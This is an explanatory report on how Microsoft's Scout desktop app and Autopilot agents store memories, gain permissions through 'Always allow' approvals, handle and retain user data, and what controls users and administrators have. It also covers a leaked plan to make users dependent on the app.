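The manager still has to send the report to the director. Before Scout sends an email from a chat, it shows her what it plans to do and waits for her to approve the action, deny it or select "Always allow". If she approves, Scout sends this one email. If she selects "Always allow", Scout also adds a pattern to its auto-approve list and from then on takes similar actions without asking.

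This also personalizes the agent, but differently from a saved preference. Two managers' agents could have the same memories and the same skill, yet one could draft reports while the other sends them.

Microsoft doesn't say what counts as a similar email. The pattern might cover this report to this director, any email to the director, or any email at all. The documentation is more specific about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. Microsoft suggests `python *.py` as one pattern users might allow. A user who adds it approves every matching Python script, including any written later.

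Scout's default settings are cautious. Microsoft's setup guide says that auto-approve is off and that all actions require confirmation, but the main guide lists some commands that run without a prompt, mostly ones that just read information. The app blocks some destructive commands outright, and users can mark folders that always require approval.

Permissions can then grow through small decisions that people are likely to make while trying to get something else done. Sutheesh noticed that his heartbeat panel listed 52 tool rules, up from 51 a few hours earlier. He didn't say what the new rule allowed, but he recommends looking into any such change.

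An approval the manager gives in a chat may not carry over to her automation. Microsoft says background modes use a more restrictive policy than conversations do. Heartbeat has its own permissions and skips any action that would normally need approval. If automations work the same way, on the first Friday the finished draft will be in her folder but won't have been emailed to the director. She would have to allow sending for background runs as well, and a report could then go to the director before she had read it.

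By then the report depends on settings and records in five places:

| Part of the report | Where it is | How the manager changes it |
|---|---|---|
| The week's facts | Emails, meetings, chats and files | Correct the source, or tell Scout |
| A remembered format | The memory list, if the app saved it | Delete the memory or state a new preference |
| The procedure | `SKILL.md` | Edit the file |
| The Friday schedule | The Automations panel | Edit or disable the automation |
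| Permission to send | The permission settings | Remove the pattern from the list |

If the report comes out wrong, she may have to check several of these before she finds the cause.

Administrators can also use the Microsoft 365 admin center to decide whether Autopilot's actions get automatic approval. In Microsoft's demonstration, Autopilot collected receipts from an inbox and filled in an expense form on a remote computer, then checked with the user before submitting it.

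### What Autopilot carries forward

The desktop app leaves the manager to connect most of these pieces, while Microsoft presents Autopilot as connecting them itself. In its October summary of new Copilot features, Microsoft (2026) says that goals shape the agent's responsibilities, while "persistent context and memory" help it keep track of the user's priorities. Quickenden (2026) writes in *Copilot Autopilot is coming…* that it can understand a person's preferences and way of working and carry context across conversations, projects and routines. If this works as described, the manager could mention in a chat that a supplier is late, and the delay would appear in Friday's report without further instruction. Neither account explains what the agent stores to make this possible, or how much of it comes from Work IQ.

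Microsoft demonstrated an Autopilot named Sebastian on stage at Ignite. Quickenden reports that it helped its user prepare for the day, coordinate meetings and work through conversations that needed a reply. In one example, it drafted 40 replies to Teams messages, ranked them by priority and put them in a queue where the user could edit them.

To do this well, an agent has to identify which of the 40 people can wait, what each conversation is about and how its user writes to each person. A stage demonstration can't show that Autopilot gets these things right for an ordinary customer, and Quickenden doesn't report how many of the drafts the user could have sent unchanged.

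The queue could also be a good source of feedback. Each edit would show how the agent's draft differed from what the user wanted to say, and 40 edited drafts would teach the agent more than a thumbs-up would. Microsoft hasn't said whether Autopilot learns from these edits.

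## Whether Scout becomes more useful, and harder to leave

In its June announcement, Microsoft wrote that Scout builds up context over time, learning how people work, what they care about and what needs to happen next. It then made a stronger promise about Work IQ, the service behind Scout, which it said carries work forward while "becoming more useful, relevant, and aligned to your priorities". On a strict reading, Microsoft promised that Work IQ would improve and only implied that Scout would.

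In TechCrunch's launch report, *Microsoft launches Scout, an OpenClaw-inspired personal assistant* (2026), Shahine said that people were turning the quirks of how they work into memories and skills, and that the agent then "becomes more capable, better understanding you and gaining more agency". But agency can grow even if capability and understanding do not. If the manager selects "Always allow" often enough, Scout will do more on its own, whether or not its work has improved.

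### The evidence so far

There seems to be no published trial, customer result or independent review that follows Scout or Autopilot over weeks of use. This isn't surprising for Autopilot, because the rollout to Frontier customers that Spataro announced was only 18 days old on 5 December. But customers have had the desktop app since June, which is long enough for a two-month trial.

Microsoft's published evidence that Scout becomes more useful over time consists of staff accounts and demonstrations. The company says it sees Scout taking on coordination for employees, pointing out risks earlier and keeping work moving without constant prompts. It gives no figures and doesn't compare employees' early use with their later use. Employees have downloaded Scout thousands of times, and Shahine told Microsoft's Command Line that he had received "hundreds if not thousands of messages" from would-be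 helpers and customers. Both show interest, but people can download an app or write to its maker before they know whether it improves with use.

Reporters covering the launch couldn't have seen Scout improve gradually either. Semafor's *Microsoft launches AI assistant powered by OpenClaw* listed scheduling across work and personal calendars, reminders about forgotten tasks and ordering from Chipotle as uses for Scout, but expressed doubt that it could file expenses.

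Sutheesh's review is the closest to a long-term account. He writes that memory is what makes Scout more useful over time, but he doesn't measure this. He had used Scout for months by June, so he must have had access before the public preview and may not be an outside reviewer. He had only six memories, but he had written four automations and a heartbeat prompt. If Scout helped him more in June than at the start, much of the gain may have come from his own work configuring it.

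### How to test the claim

A fair test would give Scout the same tasks with memory on and with memory off, both at the start and after two months. Suppose the manager and several colleagues do this and record how many minutes they spend correcting each result. The numbers here are invented:

| | First week | After two months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory off | 12 minutes | 8 minutes | 4 fewer |
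| Memory on | 12 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 fewer |

Correction time fell by six minutes with memory on and by four with memory off, so memory would account for two of the six minutes. The other four must have come from something else, such as a newer model or users who had learned to write clearer requests. A company that tested only with memory on would report that correction time had halved, but couldn't separate memory's effect from these other causes.

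An organization could run a rough version of this test itself. The memory panel in Sutheesh's copy has Export, Import and Clear All buttons, so a tester could save the memories to a file, clear them, run the tasks and then reload the memories. The app would save new memories during the "off" runs, so the tester would have to clear those too. Session history is a bigger problem, because Scout could search it and find its own answers from the first round.

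Correction time could also be misleading. If Scout has saved that the manager favors one supplier, it might recommend that supplier even when a competitor has made a better bid. She would probably accept the recommendation without changes, and her lack of corrections would count as an improvement. To catch this, in some tasks the user's saved preference should conflict with the right answer, and whoever grades the results should not know which ones used memory. A few tasks should also depend on facts that have changed since Scout saved them.

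### Results from a different Microsoft product

*Making agent memory more reliable, transparent, and production-ready* (Microsoft, 2026) reports "about a 5% improvement" on two benchmarks, STATE-Bench and Tau-Bench, when Microsoft turned on a feature called procedural memory. The measurement was for Foundry Agent Service, which developers use to build and run their own agents, rather than Scout.

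The feature saves methods for doing tasks. It reviews records of an agent's past work for successful patterns, wasted effort and missing steps, then writes entries that state when a procedure applies and what to do, including the order of actions and any required checks. When a similar task comes up, it adds the relevant entries to the model's input. For instance, an agent that once skipped checking a customer's eligibility before issuing a refund could receive an explicit instruction to check it.

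STATE-Bench is relevant to the claim about Scout because Microsoft designed it to measure whether agents improve with experience on realistic business tasks. The reported 5 percent gain could mean that a score of 50 rose to 55, or that it rose to 52.5. Microsoft also says it tracks a consistency measure called pass^5, which by the usual definition counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds on all five of five attempts. If the attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time has a pass^5 score of 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. It would reach 64 percent by succeeding on about 91.5 percent of single attempts. So if the reported gain is in pass^5, the improvement on single attempts could be quite small.

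Either way, the result shows that a memory of procedures can help an agent somewhat. It is weak evidence that Scout comes to match one person's priorities, because an agent can learn to follow a refund policy without learning anything about the employee who uses it. Microsoft also hasn't said that Scout has this feature. Scout's nearest documented equivalent is a skill, which the user writes.

### The leaked plan

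On 2 June, the day Microsoft announced Scout, 404 Media's *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant* reported that the people building it had planned for users to become dependent on it. The article cited an internal document called "ClawPilot: Overview and Plan with Project Lobster", which described three phases "from addictive app to agentic platform", the first of which was "Make people addicted."

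404 Media's follow-up, *Satya Nadella ‘Not Sure’ Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI*, quoted more of the plan. In the first phase, Microsoft would keep shipping the standalone app, attract more users and build "the skill and tool ecosystem that makes people depend on it daily". According to the plan, this was already happening "organically". *Microsoft literally wants to 'make people addicted' to AI* (Simons, 2026) reported that the app would connect to more AI services and gain new features in the later phases.

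The document listed Shahine and Werner as its authors. According to a note in it, they had created it "turn-by-turn with AI" and a human had verified every sentence. A language model may therefore have written the word "addicted", but if the note is accurate, a person read it and left it in.

One Microsoft employee told 404 Media that addiction should never be part of a product's strategy and that the document was "saying the quiet part out loud". But another suggested that every major technology company wants its software to be addictive. Both spoke anonymously.

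Nadella responded on 4 June in a message that went to about 50 top engineers, according to The Decoder's *Satya Nadella publicly torches a VP's plan to make Microsoft's AI agent*. He called addiction "absolutely a non goal" and wrote that he wasn't sure what the document was or who was "writing and leaking this nonsense". He added that whoever was responsible might want to work elsewhere. 404 Media replied that its original article had named both authors, and that one of them was the corporate vice president in charge of Scout. Landes noted in *Microsoft’s Leaked Plan to “Make People Addicted” to AI Assistant* that the leaked material listed Nadella as a user of the internal version. But he could easily have used the app without reading the plan.

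Microsoft told Simons's publication, Android Authority, that Scout was for helping people get tasks done, "not encouraging dependency", and that the goal was "more time back" rather than more screen time. Kotaku considered the point about screen time a distraction, because the document clearly used "addicted" to mean dependent. That reading fits the phrase about people depending on the app daily. The manager could spend five minutes a day looking at Scout and still be unable to produce her Friday report without it. But Microsoft also denied encouraging dependency, which directly contradicts the document.

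The leak is good evidence that Scout's leaders wanted people to rely on it every day and were willing to call this addiction in writing. It is much weaker evidence of manipulative design. The quoted passages mention skills and tools, which would also make the agent useful, but not tricks such as streaks or constant notifications. Because the same features would encourage reliance and make the agent useful, Nadella's message may not have changed the product much.

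### What a user could take to another agent

TechCrunch's launch report made a similar point without relying on the leak. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian version of the report, the cycle of customization resembles what made consumer AI tools "sticky": the more people put into training an assistant, the harder it is to give up. How hard it would be for the manager to give up Scout depends on how much of that training she can take with her.

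| What she has built up in the desktop app | Can she move it? |
|---|---|
| Saved memories | Probably, with the Export button that Sutheesh found, unless her organization has disabled it |
| Custom skills | Yes, by copying the `SKILL.md` files |
| Automations and the heartbeat prompt | By hand, by copying each prompt and setting up its schedule again |
| Session history | It is in her OneDrive, but another agent may not be able to use it |
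| Approved actions | No documented export; she would approve them again |
| What Work IQ has inferred | No documented export; another agent would have to work it out from her email and files |

Microsoft's guide to the app explains how to view and delete memories but doesn't mention exporting them. Sutheesh's copy could export the whole store to a file, which he recommends for switching devices, but he doesn't give the file's format. Another agent might not be able to import the file, but if the entries are short, ordinary text, a user could paste them into almost any assistant.

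Her employer may not allow this. The security settings guide in Field Journal advises organizations to disable memory export where users could take out sensitive content. Sutheesh blurred his own six entries before publishing his screenshots because they included customer references and internal project codenames. Employees could easily be barred from taking the memories that would help a new agent most. Microsoft also says it supports data portability requests, in which people ask for a copy of their personal data, but that is presumably slower than exporting the memories directly.

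Skills are easier to move because they are plain text. Another agent could follow the manager's report skill if it had access to the same email, meetings and files. A skill that relies on one of Scout's bundled skills, such as the one for Loop, would need more rewriting. Microsoft documents how to import automations from GitHub, the code-hosting site, but not how to export them. Retyping one should take only a few minutes, though.

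For someone with a setup like Sutheesh's, moving all this would probably take an afternoon, so the desktop app's documented features create only mild lock-in. Replacing what Work IQ contributes would take longer. If the manager's company keeps Microsoft 365 and lets the new agent read it, the agent will have the same emails and files but will have to work out for itself which projects matter and who works on them. If she changes employers, she loses access to that data whichever agent she uses.

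Autopilot will probably be harder to leave, because it pursues longer-term goals and colleagues deal with it directly. There is no comparable account of what a user can export from it. Even with a perfect export, the manager's colleagues would have to get used to a different agent, and anything Autopilot was following up on would need a careful handover.

### Attachment as a sign of value

One can reasonably argue that none of this is a problem. People depend on their calendars and would be annoyed to lose them, because calendars are useful. A manager would also find it hard to replace a human assistant of ten years, largely because the assistant has learned so much about the job. If Scout learns as Microsoft says it does, users should become attached to it, and their reluctance to leave would be a sign that the product works.

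Scout also differs from a social network in how it makes money. Microsoft sells it for work and doesn't need people to spend more time looking at it, so "more time back" is a plausible goal. But Microsoft bills for Autopilot by usage, so it earns more when customers hand over more work, which gives it a financial interest in their relying on the agent.

The argument from value is strongest when leaving is easy. Suppose Scout saves the manager three hours a week, and a rival would save her three and a half. If moving takes two hours, she recovers the time in four weeks and will probably switch. If it takes 20 hours, she needs 40 weeks and may well stay with the worse agent. Scout saves her three hours a week in both cases. So neither Microsoft nor her employer can conclude just from how few users leave whether Scout is the better agent or only the one that already has her memories.

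## What data is kept, where and for how long

The Scout desktop app stores the manager's data partly in her OneDrive and partly on her laptop. It also sends text to a language model elsewhere whenever it works on a request. Microsoft's contractual promises depend on where the data is, and its documentation omits most retention periods.

### What the desktop app keeps

Microsoft says in its responsible-AI Q&A that session and memory data are stored in the user's OneDrive and stay inside the organization's tenant. The company's Data Protection Addendum (DPA), the part of its contracts that deals with customers' personal data, covers both. It doesn't cover automation instructions or the output of MCP servers, which stay on the user's device. MCP servers are programs that connect agents to tools and data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol.

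Most of the evidence about default settings comes from *Microsoft Scout — Secure Configuration Guide* (Sutheesh, 2026), which lists the settings in version 0.23 of the app. *Microsoft Scout — Automations, Memory, Heartbeats* (Sutheesh, 2026) describes a profile folder on the user's computer. In the table, "not documented" means neither Microsoft nor Sutheesh gives an answer.

| Data | Where it is | Does it sync to the cloud? | How long it lasts | Source |
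|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | The user's OneDrive, and apparently a local profile folder | Yes by default; the user can choose local-only | No period documented; one copy had a cap of 200 memories | Microsoft; Sutheesh |
| Session history | The user's OneDrive, and apparently the local profile folder | Yes | Indefinitely, unless the user turns on automatic deletion | Microsoft; Sutheesh |
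| Files in the workspace folder | A folder that the user chooses on the computer | Only if that folder syncs; the default in Sutheesh's copy was a OneDrive folder | Not documented | Microsoft; Sutheesh |
| Custom skills | `~/.copilot/skills/` or `~/.copilot/m-skills/` | Only those in `m-skills` | Not documented | Microsoft |
| Automations | The user's computer | No sync documented | Not documented | Microsoft |
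| Output of MCP servers | The user's computer | No sync documented | Not documented | Microsoft |
| Activity logs | Visible in the app; storage location not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Microsoft; Sutheesh |
| Diagnostic data | Microsoft receives usage data and crash reports by default | It leaves the computer | Not documented | Sutheesh |

Microsoft mentions only OneDrive as a place where memories are stored, while Sutheesh describes a local store with optional cloud sync. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the app works from a local copy and keeps another in OneDrive. If the manager chose local-only storage, her memories would presumably exist only on her laptop, and Microsoft doesn't say whether the DPA would still cover them.

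Sutheesh's *Microsoft Scout — The Complete Guide* (2026) reports that uninstalling Scout leaves the local profile folder in place, so settings, memories and skills come back if the user reinstalls it. Cookies and cached data also remain until someone clears them. An employee who uninstalls Scout before handing in a laptop could leave Scout's saved memories on it.

By default, the app never deletes session history, but the organization's own rules may matter more. Microsoft says its standard OneDrive controls apply to session and memory data, depending on how the customer has configured Purview, Microsoft's data-governance tools. A company that keeps everything in OneDrive for seven years would presumably keep Scout's sessions that long too.

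MCP output could contain more personal data than the term suggests. Sutheesh says that Scout includes Work IQ as an MCP server. If the app stores Work IQ's answers the same way it stores other MCP output, passages from the manager's email could be on her laptop, where the DPA doesn't cover them, even though the original messages are in the tenant.

The activity logs may contain similar material. Microsoft says each heartbeat entry shows what Scout did and when. The automation history that Sutheesh describes also records what each run flagged for the user. An entry for an inbox check could easily include a customer's name and complaint.

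Diagnostic data should be less revealing. Scout's settings page describes it as operational data, such as session and feature usage events, and says "No conversation content is collected." Sutheesh lists crash reporting as a separate setting, also on by default, but doesn't say what the reports contain.

### One request, from the laptop to a model and back

Microsoft's description of Scout as running locally applies only to the app. The model runs elsewhere, and if the app loses its connection, work pauses until it reconnects.

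Suppose the manager types "Find 30 minutes with the supplier next week." Microsoft doesn't publish the exact sequence that follows, but agents that use tools generally work like this:

1. The app assembles the model's input. This includes her request, any earlier messages in the conversation, the app's own instructions, and whatever memories and skills the app has selected.
2. The app sends the input through the GitHub Copilot SDK to GitHub Copilot, which passes it to a model provider. Anthropic makes the default model in Sutheesh's copy.
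3. The model returns an instruction to search the calendar. The app runs the search, using the manager's Microsoft 365 sign-in.
4. The app adds the calendar results to the input and sends it all through GitHub Copilot again.
5. The model proposes Thursday at 11. Once the manager approves, the app creates the meeting in her Microsoft 365 calendar and saves the session to her OneDrive.

The manager typed only a few words, so most of the personal data probably leaves in step 4, when the app sends what it has found. A harder request might need a dozen searches, each adding more text, and the later inputs usually repeat the earlier results.

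| What the app may send | Example | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The supplier's name | The manager and the supplier |
| A saved memory | "No meetings before 10:00 because of the school run" | The manager and her son |
| Calendar entries | "Dentist", or "Redundancy planning with HR" | The manager and her colleagues |
| An email that Scout finds | A message from the supplier about late payments | The supplier and its staff |
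| Contents of a file | A list of customers and their contacts | People who may never have heard of Scout |

The app might not send all of this for one meeting. But many of the people in these records haven't chosen to use Scout, and the manager may not realize she is sending their data to a model provider.

Sensitivity labels don't prevent this. When the manager opens an email labelled "Confidential", the app raises the sensitivity level of the session and, according to Microsoft, won't write the labelled content to unprotected places such as Teams channels. But the model still has to receive the text to summarize it, and Microsoft says that label enforcement doesn't apply to GitHub Copilot's processing.

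Background work presumably follows the same route, since every heartbeat run needs at least one model request. Microsoft says that the emails and Teams messages a heartbeat sends contain only generic content, never private data. That rule does not limit the data sent to the model.

### What Microsoft told administrators

Microsoft disclosed from the start that Scout processed some data outside Microsoft 365. *What is Microsoft Scout?* (Jain, 2026) dates Microsoft's notice to administrators, MC1332811, to 2 June, the day of the announcement. The notice, which itelio reproduced, included a standard question about whether the product stores new customer data, where, and whether the storage is temporary or permanent. Microsoft answered yes and wrote that the preview included "data paths outside Microsoft 365", such as GitHub-based inference (running the model through GitHub). It said these could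 involve additional handling of customer data, but didn't say where that data would be kept or for how long.

The notice advised administrators to review Scout with their security and compliance staff before enabling it. According to Microsoft's *Admin access overview*, an administrator must also sign an attestation for the organization, in addition to enrolling in Frontier, because of the outside processing. The overview gives GitHub as the example of "third-party inference paths", but Microsoft owns GitHub, so the term better fits the model providers behind it.

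Microsoft's preview terms governed Scout as a whole, and its Data Protection Addendum (DPA) also applied to memories and sessions in OneDrive. Microsoft says GitHub Copilot, which processes the model requests, "operates under separate terms". It says several Microsoft 365 protections don't apply to that processing, including retention policies, eDiscovery (the search of company records for legal cases) and commitments about where data stays.

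The terms for a single memory can therefore change as the app uses it. The DPA covers the manager's ten o'clock rule while it is in OneDrive, but once the app copies the rule into a request, GitHub Copilot's terms govern the copy. If Microsoft has committed to storing her company's data in the EU, that commitment doesn't extend to the copy. Sutheesh recommends setting the app's telemetry region to match such a commitment, but that setting is for diagnostic data and wouldn't change where the model runs.

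An administrator who reads only the app's general FAQ could easily miss this. Microsoft says there that Scout operates within "your Microsoft 365 security boundaries". Further down, it says that the GitHub Copilot SDK might connect to external models as a subprocessor (a company that handles data on another processor's behalf). For details of the providers, it refers readers to the documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot, a different product from GitHub Copilot.

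Microsoft's Scout documentation doesn't state how long GitHub Copilot or a model provider keeps the requests. This is the most important of the missing retention periods, because neither the user's deletion setting nor the organization's Microsoft 365 retention policies would apply to those copies.

### Whether the data trains models

Microsoft says that Scout doesn't train AI models on users' data. The statement is at the end of the data section in the desktop app's responsible-AI Q&A, with no exceptions listed. It is reasonable to read it as a commitment about what Microsoft does with data through Scout.

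It is less clear whether the statement binds GitHub or the model providers. The same section puts GitHub Copilot under separate terms but doesn't summarize their provisions on training, so customers who want assurance about the data's whole route have to check those terms. Scout requires a GitHub Copilot Business or Enterprise license, so the terms for organizations apply, and these may differ from the terms for individual subscribers.

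The statement also isn't evidence about Autopilot, a later product with its own data flows. Microsoft may well make the same promise for Autopilot, but this Q&A is about the desktop app.

### What Autopilot keeps

Microsoft's November documentation for Autopilot says a good deal about where the agent works but little about where its data is.

| Data | What Microsoft documents | What it leaves unexplained |
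|---|---|---|
| Memories | Autopilot has persistent memory | Where it is and how long it lasts |
| Sessions | They run in the cloud, and also on managed devices if the organization allows it | Where the records are and how long they last |
| Files | Autopilot has access to OneDrive | Where it keeps its own working files |
| Skills, goals and routines | Users set goals and routines in plain language, and skills extend what the agent can do | Where all three are and how long they last |
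| Activity and usage records | Administrators see adoption, spending, session trends, and the most-used tools and models | How detailed the underlying records are and how long they last |
| Diagnostic data | Not documented | What Microsoft collects, where it is and how long it lasts |

Autopilot runs on dedicated cloud computing capacity instead of the user's laptop and, according to Microsoft, "within your tenant security boundary". The desktop app already kept its memories and sessions in the tenant, but it keeps recurring instructions and tool output on the laptop. Autopilot probably stores these in the cloud too, since it continues to work when the laptop is off. Some data may still be stored on managed devices if an organization allows sessions on them.

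Microsoft doesn't say whether the model requests also stay inside that boundary. Its setup requirements for Autopilot include usage-based billing but not a GitHub Copilot license, which suggests that the requests no longer go through GitHub Copilot. Spataro wrote at Ignite that employees can choose models from OpenAI or Anthropic in Copilot, within their organization's policies. He was describing Copilot as a whole, so this doesn't establish which companies process Autopilot's requests or under what terms.

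Because Autopilot is now part of the Copilot app, customers might assume that Copilot's retention rules apply to Autopilot's memory. Microsoft says in its Microsoft 365 Copilot documentation that if a user deletes every chat containing a piece of information, Copilot takes up to seven days to remove that information from what it has learned from chat history. If the user or an administrator turns off learning from chat history, the deletion takes 30 days.

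In May, the same documentation said that Purview retention policies didn't apply to Copilot memory. On 4 October, Asböck (2026) reported in *Microsoft Purview Retention Policies for Copilot Memory* that when users edit or delete a memory, Purview now keeps the earlier version for the period set in the retention policy. Later that month, Redmond (2026) described this in *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory* as part of a wider change that also separated the rules for Copilot interactions from those for Teams. Microsoft's Autopilot documentation doesn't say that any of these rules cover the agent's own memory.

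### Does Scout use Windows Recall?

Recall is a Windows feature that records screen activity so people can later search for things they have seen. Security researchers criticized it heavily, partly because the recordings could include passwords and private messages. If Scout's memory depended on Recall, the app would have a record of nearly everything on the manager's screen.

MindStudio, which sells a platform for building agents, says in *What Is Microsoft Scout?* that Recall supplies the raw data for Scout's memory and that this data stays on the device by default. It also says that full functionality requires a Copilot+ PC, a Windows computer with a dedicated AI chip.

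According to Microsoft's documentation, Scout's memories are stored in OneDrive as well as on the device. The documentation also contradicts the claim that Scout's memory depends on Recall, a Windows feature that captures the screen. Scout requires Windows 11 or macOS 12, and Microsoft doesn't mention a Copilot+ PC, which Recall needs. Recall can't provide the Mac version's memory because it runs only on Windows. Microsoft's list of Scout's AI features includes memory and session history but not Recall. Scout's three provenance labels mark memories as inferred in a session, imported or taken from an external source such as an email, and none of them refers to screen recordings.

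MindStudio's article has other errors that make it a poor source. It says Scout isn't a standalone application, although users download and open it like any other, and it describes a rollout during 2024 and 2025, before Microsoft announced the product. Scout's screenshots may have added to the confusion, but Microsoft describes them as pictures of web pages in the browser that Scout controls.

The mistake could matter in practice because MindStudio advises organizations to align their Recall settings with their data retention policies before they deploy Scout. An administrator who did only that would not affect the memories in OneDrive, the tool output on the laptop or the requests to GitHub Copilot.

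## What users and administrators can see and control

A user of the Scout desktop app can see what it has saved about her and delete any of it. Her employer can decide whether she gets the app and which files, websites and models it may use, but neither Microsoft nor Sutheesh documents a setting that lets an employer turn memory off. Microsoft describes more administrator controls for Autopilot, but none for memory.

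### The list of memories

To see what Scout has saved, the manager opens Settings and selects "View memories" in the Memory section. In its guide to the desktop app, Microsoft tells users to review their memories there and delete any that are no longer relevant. In Sutheesh's copy, the Settings page also showed how many memories the app had stored. The manager could check that number now and then to see whether the app had been saving things without her noticing.

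Microsoft doesn't describe a way to edit a memory. In its setup guide, it says the Memory setting is for viewing and managing stored preferences, which could include editing, but the steps it gives elsewhere cover only reviewing and deleting. If the list includes "no meetings before 10:00" and the manager now wants to start at 9:00, she can delete the entry, tell Scout the new rule in a chat, and check that the app has saved it. She might also be able to export her memories, edit the file and import it again, but the app would presumably label the entries as imported, and she would lose the record of their original sources.

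No documented setting turns off saving, either. Of the 30 settings in Sutheesh's security guide, only cloud sync and export are specifically for memory. Turning off sync changes where the memories are, but the app still makes them. The Clear All button he found elsewhere in the app empties the list, but the app can then start filling it again. The manager could also tell Scout not to remember something, but the model might not obey, so she would still have to check.

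Deleting a memory probably doesn't delete the conversation, email or file it came from. Microsoft only describes deleting the memory itself.

A user who wants Scout to forget a subject completely may have trouble removing the conversation where it came up. Suppose she mentioned a hospital appointment while rearranging her week. She can delete the memory in a few seconds, but Microsoft explains only how to search past sessions, not how to delete one. Automatic deletion is based on age, so she would have to wait for it to remove the hospital conversation, and it would also remove her other conversations from the same period.

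### Tools and folders

Users can also limit what Scout can access, which indirectly limits what it can remember. The desktop app has switches for four groups of tools: file access, shell commands, the browser and Work IQ. Memory isn't one of these groups. Microsoft says that when a group is off, its tools don't appear in the model's instructions, so the model can't use them.

Turning off Work IQ, which is on by default, may not keep Scout out of a user's email. Scout could probably still list her unread messages, because it doesn't need Work IQ for simple jobs. Microsoft describes connecting Scout to email, calendar, Teams and OneDrive as an optional step during setup, so leaving them unconnected would be a surer way to keep it out of her mailbox. Any memories Scout had already saved from Work IQ's answers would presumably remain until she deleted them.

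The file switch has a similar weakness. Scout can run some shell commands without asking, including `cat`, which prints the contents of a file. If a user turns off file access but leaves the shell on, as it is by default, Scout may still be able to read her files.

A user can mark a folder's path as sensitive. Scout then has to ask before it reads or writes anything there, even if it could normally do so automatically. Heartbeat skips actions that would need approval, so it should not read or write anything in a marked folder while the user is away.

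But approving access doesn't control what Scout remembers. Suppose the manager marks her salaries folder and later lets Scout open one spreadsheet to check a total. The documentation doesn't rule out the app saving a figure from that spreadsheet as a memory. If the app saved one, Scout could use it in later conversations without opening the folder or asking her.

Scout also asks before it saves a file outside its workspace folder. In Sutheesh's screenshot, the choices are to allow the action once, allow it for the session, allow it everywhere or deny it. He was saving one drawing to his Downloads folder, but according to the warning on the card, "Always allow" would let Scout write to everything in that folder.

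### What the organization's settings do to memory

The three steps an administrator must complete for the desktop app (Frontier enrollment, the attestation and the Intune policy) control who can use it, but not what it remembers. In the Frontier settings, administrators can choose no access, all users or specific users.

The attestation form has no settings. Sutheesh's screenshots show that an administrator accepts the terms for the whole organization, then enters its name and tenant ID. The terms mention only memory's storage in OneDrive and the rules that apply to it there. The form doesn't collect the administrator's name automatically, so an organization that wants to know later who accepted the terms should keep its own record.

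The required Intune policy, still listed in the Intune menu as "Allow Clawpilot Frontier access", controls whether people on a given device can sign in. Microsoft says that if the policy is off, users might see a waitlist screen and be unable to sign in. An administrator who switched it off after a trial would therefore probably lock employees out of their memory lists, while the memories remained in OneDrive. It would be better to ask employees to review and delete their memories first.

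Sutheesh names several other device policies that Microsoft supplies. The table includes the ones most relevant to memory. The right-hand column is mostly inference, because Microsoft doesn't describe these controls in terms of memory.

| Control for the desktop app | What it decides | Likely effect on memory |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier enrollment | Who can get early-access products | No access means no new memories; existing ones probably stay |
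| Attestation | Whether the organization accepts the preview terms | None |
| Intune sign-in policy | Whether people on a device can sign in | The same as for Frontier enrollment |
| `RestrictToWorkspace` | Whether Scout can use files outside its workspace folder | Fewer files from which to make memories |
| `DisableHeartbeat` and `DisableWorkflows` | Whether heartbeat and automations can run | No memories from background work |
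| `ForcePrompt` | Whether a person must approve every action | Unclear, because saving a memory may not count as an action |
| `DisabledModels` and `DisabledProviders` | Which AI models and companies Scout can use | Limits which companies receive memories in requests |

The settings for memory sync and export are not among these policies. Sutheesh recommends that some organizations restrict both, but he lists them as settings on the app's own Settings page. It isn't clear how an employer could enforce either restriction on an employee who can open that page. Sutheesh's table of policies dates from June and may be incomplete, but administrators can check the full list, which Microsoft publishes with the Intune templates on GitHub.

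On the available evidence, an organization can't enforce a rule that staff use the desktop app without memory. It can block the app or ask staff to clear their lists.

### Identity and activity records

The desktop app acts under the user's identity, not its own, as itelio's copy of Microsoft's notice confirms. This makes it harder for an administrator to find out afterwards what the agent did. If the app sends the director an email, Microsoft 365's records will probably list the manager as the sender, and an investigator would need other evidence to tell whether she or Scout sent it.

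Autopilot has its own identity, so its actions should be easier to separate from its user's. But users and administrators can't tell from that identity why it acted. For example, if an Autopilot keeps declining nine o'clock meetings because of the manager's old rule about the school run, the calendar record could show which agent declined them without showing that an outdated memory was the reason.

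The desktop app shows users a little more. Microsoft says they can open any heartbeat entry to see its full details and can view an automation's past runs. It doesn't say whether those details include the memories Scout used. The guide also doesn't mention any Purview audit record of the app saving, changing or deleting a memory.

Agent 365, Microsoft's main tool for overseeing agents, keeps a register of an organization's agents and connects it to Entra and Purview. Microsoft says in its overview that administrators can use the tool to manage an agent's access and lifecycle and to apply compliance policies. *What's new in Microsoft Agent 365*, by Microsoft (2026), reports that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents since the service launched in May.

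At Ignite, Microsoft added a view of each agent's current risk, in preview, and new controls for agents that run on employees' own computers. Security staff can use these to restrict a risky agent without cutting off the employee who uses it. That would be useful for the Scout desktop app, which signs in as the employee, but it isn't clear from the Ignite announcement which of the new controls work with Scout. Microsoft implies that Scout appears in the admin center's list of agents by advising administrators who can't see it there to check that their own account is in Frontier.

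For some agents from other companies, Agent 365 can also show what someone asked the agent to do, which tools it used and whether it succeeded. Microsoft doesn't describe any Agent 365 feature that shows an agent's memories or lets an administrator correct them.

### A confidential email

Microsoft promised in June that an organization's Purview policies, including sensitivity labels and data loss prevention (rules that stop sensitive data from leaving), would apply "in the moment, before anything is sent or written". The desktop app's documentation is more specific and leaves a gap for memory.

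Suppose the finance director emails the manager that the company will drop a supplier in March. The email is labeled "Confidential", and the manager asks Scout to summarize it.

Reading the email raises the session's sensitivity level, which the app displays. Scout then doesn't write the labelled content to unprotected places, which Microsoft says include Teams channels, plain text files and external tools. If the manager asks Scout to share classified content anyway, it reminds her of the session's level and asks her to confirm. Microsoft's descriptions of the block and the confirmation don't fully agree. Scout may block some destinations completely and only warn about others, or the manager may be able to override the block by confirming.

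Next, she asks for a Word document about the change of supplier. Microsoft says users should label documents from such a session before sharing them externally. According to the attestation terms in Sutheesh's screenshot, Scout displays existing labels but doesn't apply new ones. Her document therefore starts without a label, and a loss-prevention rule that looks for the label won't catch the document until she adds it.

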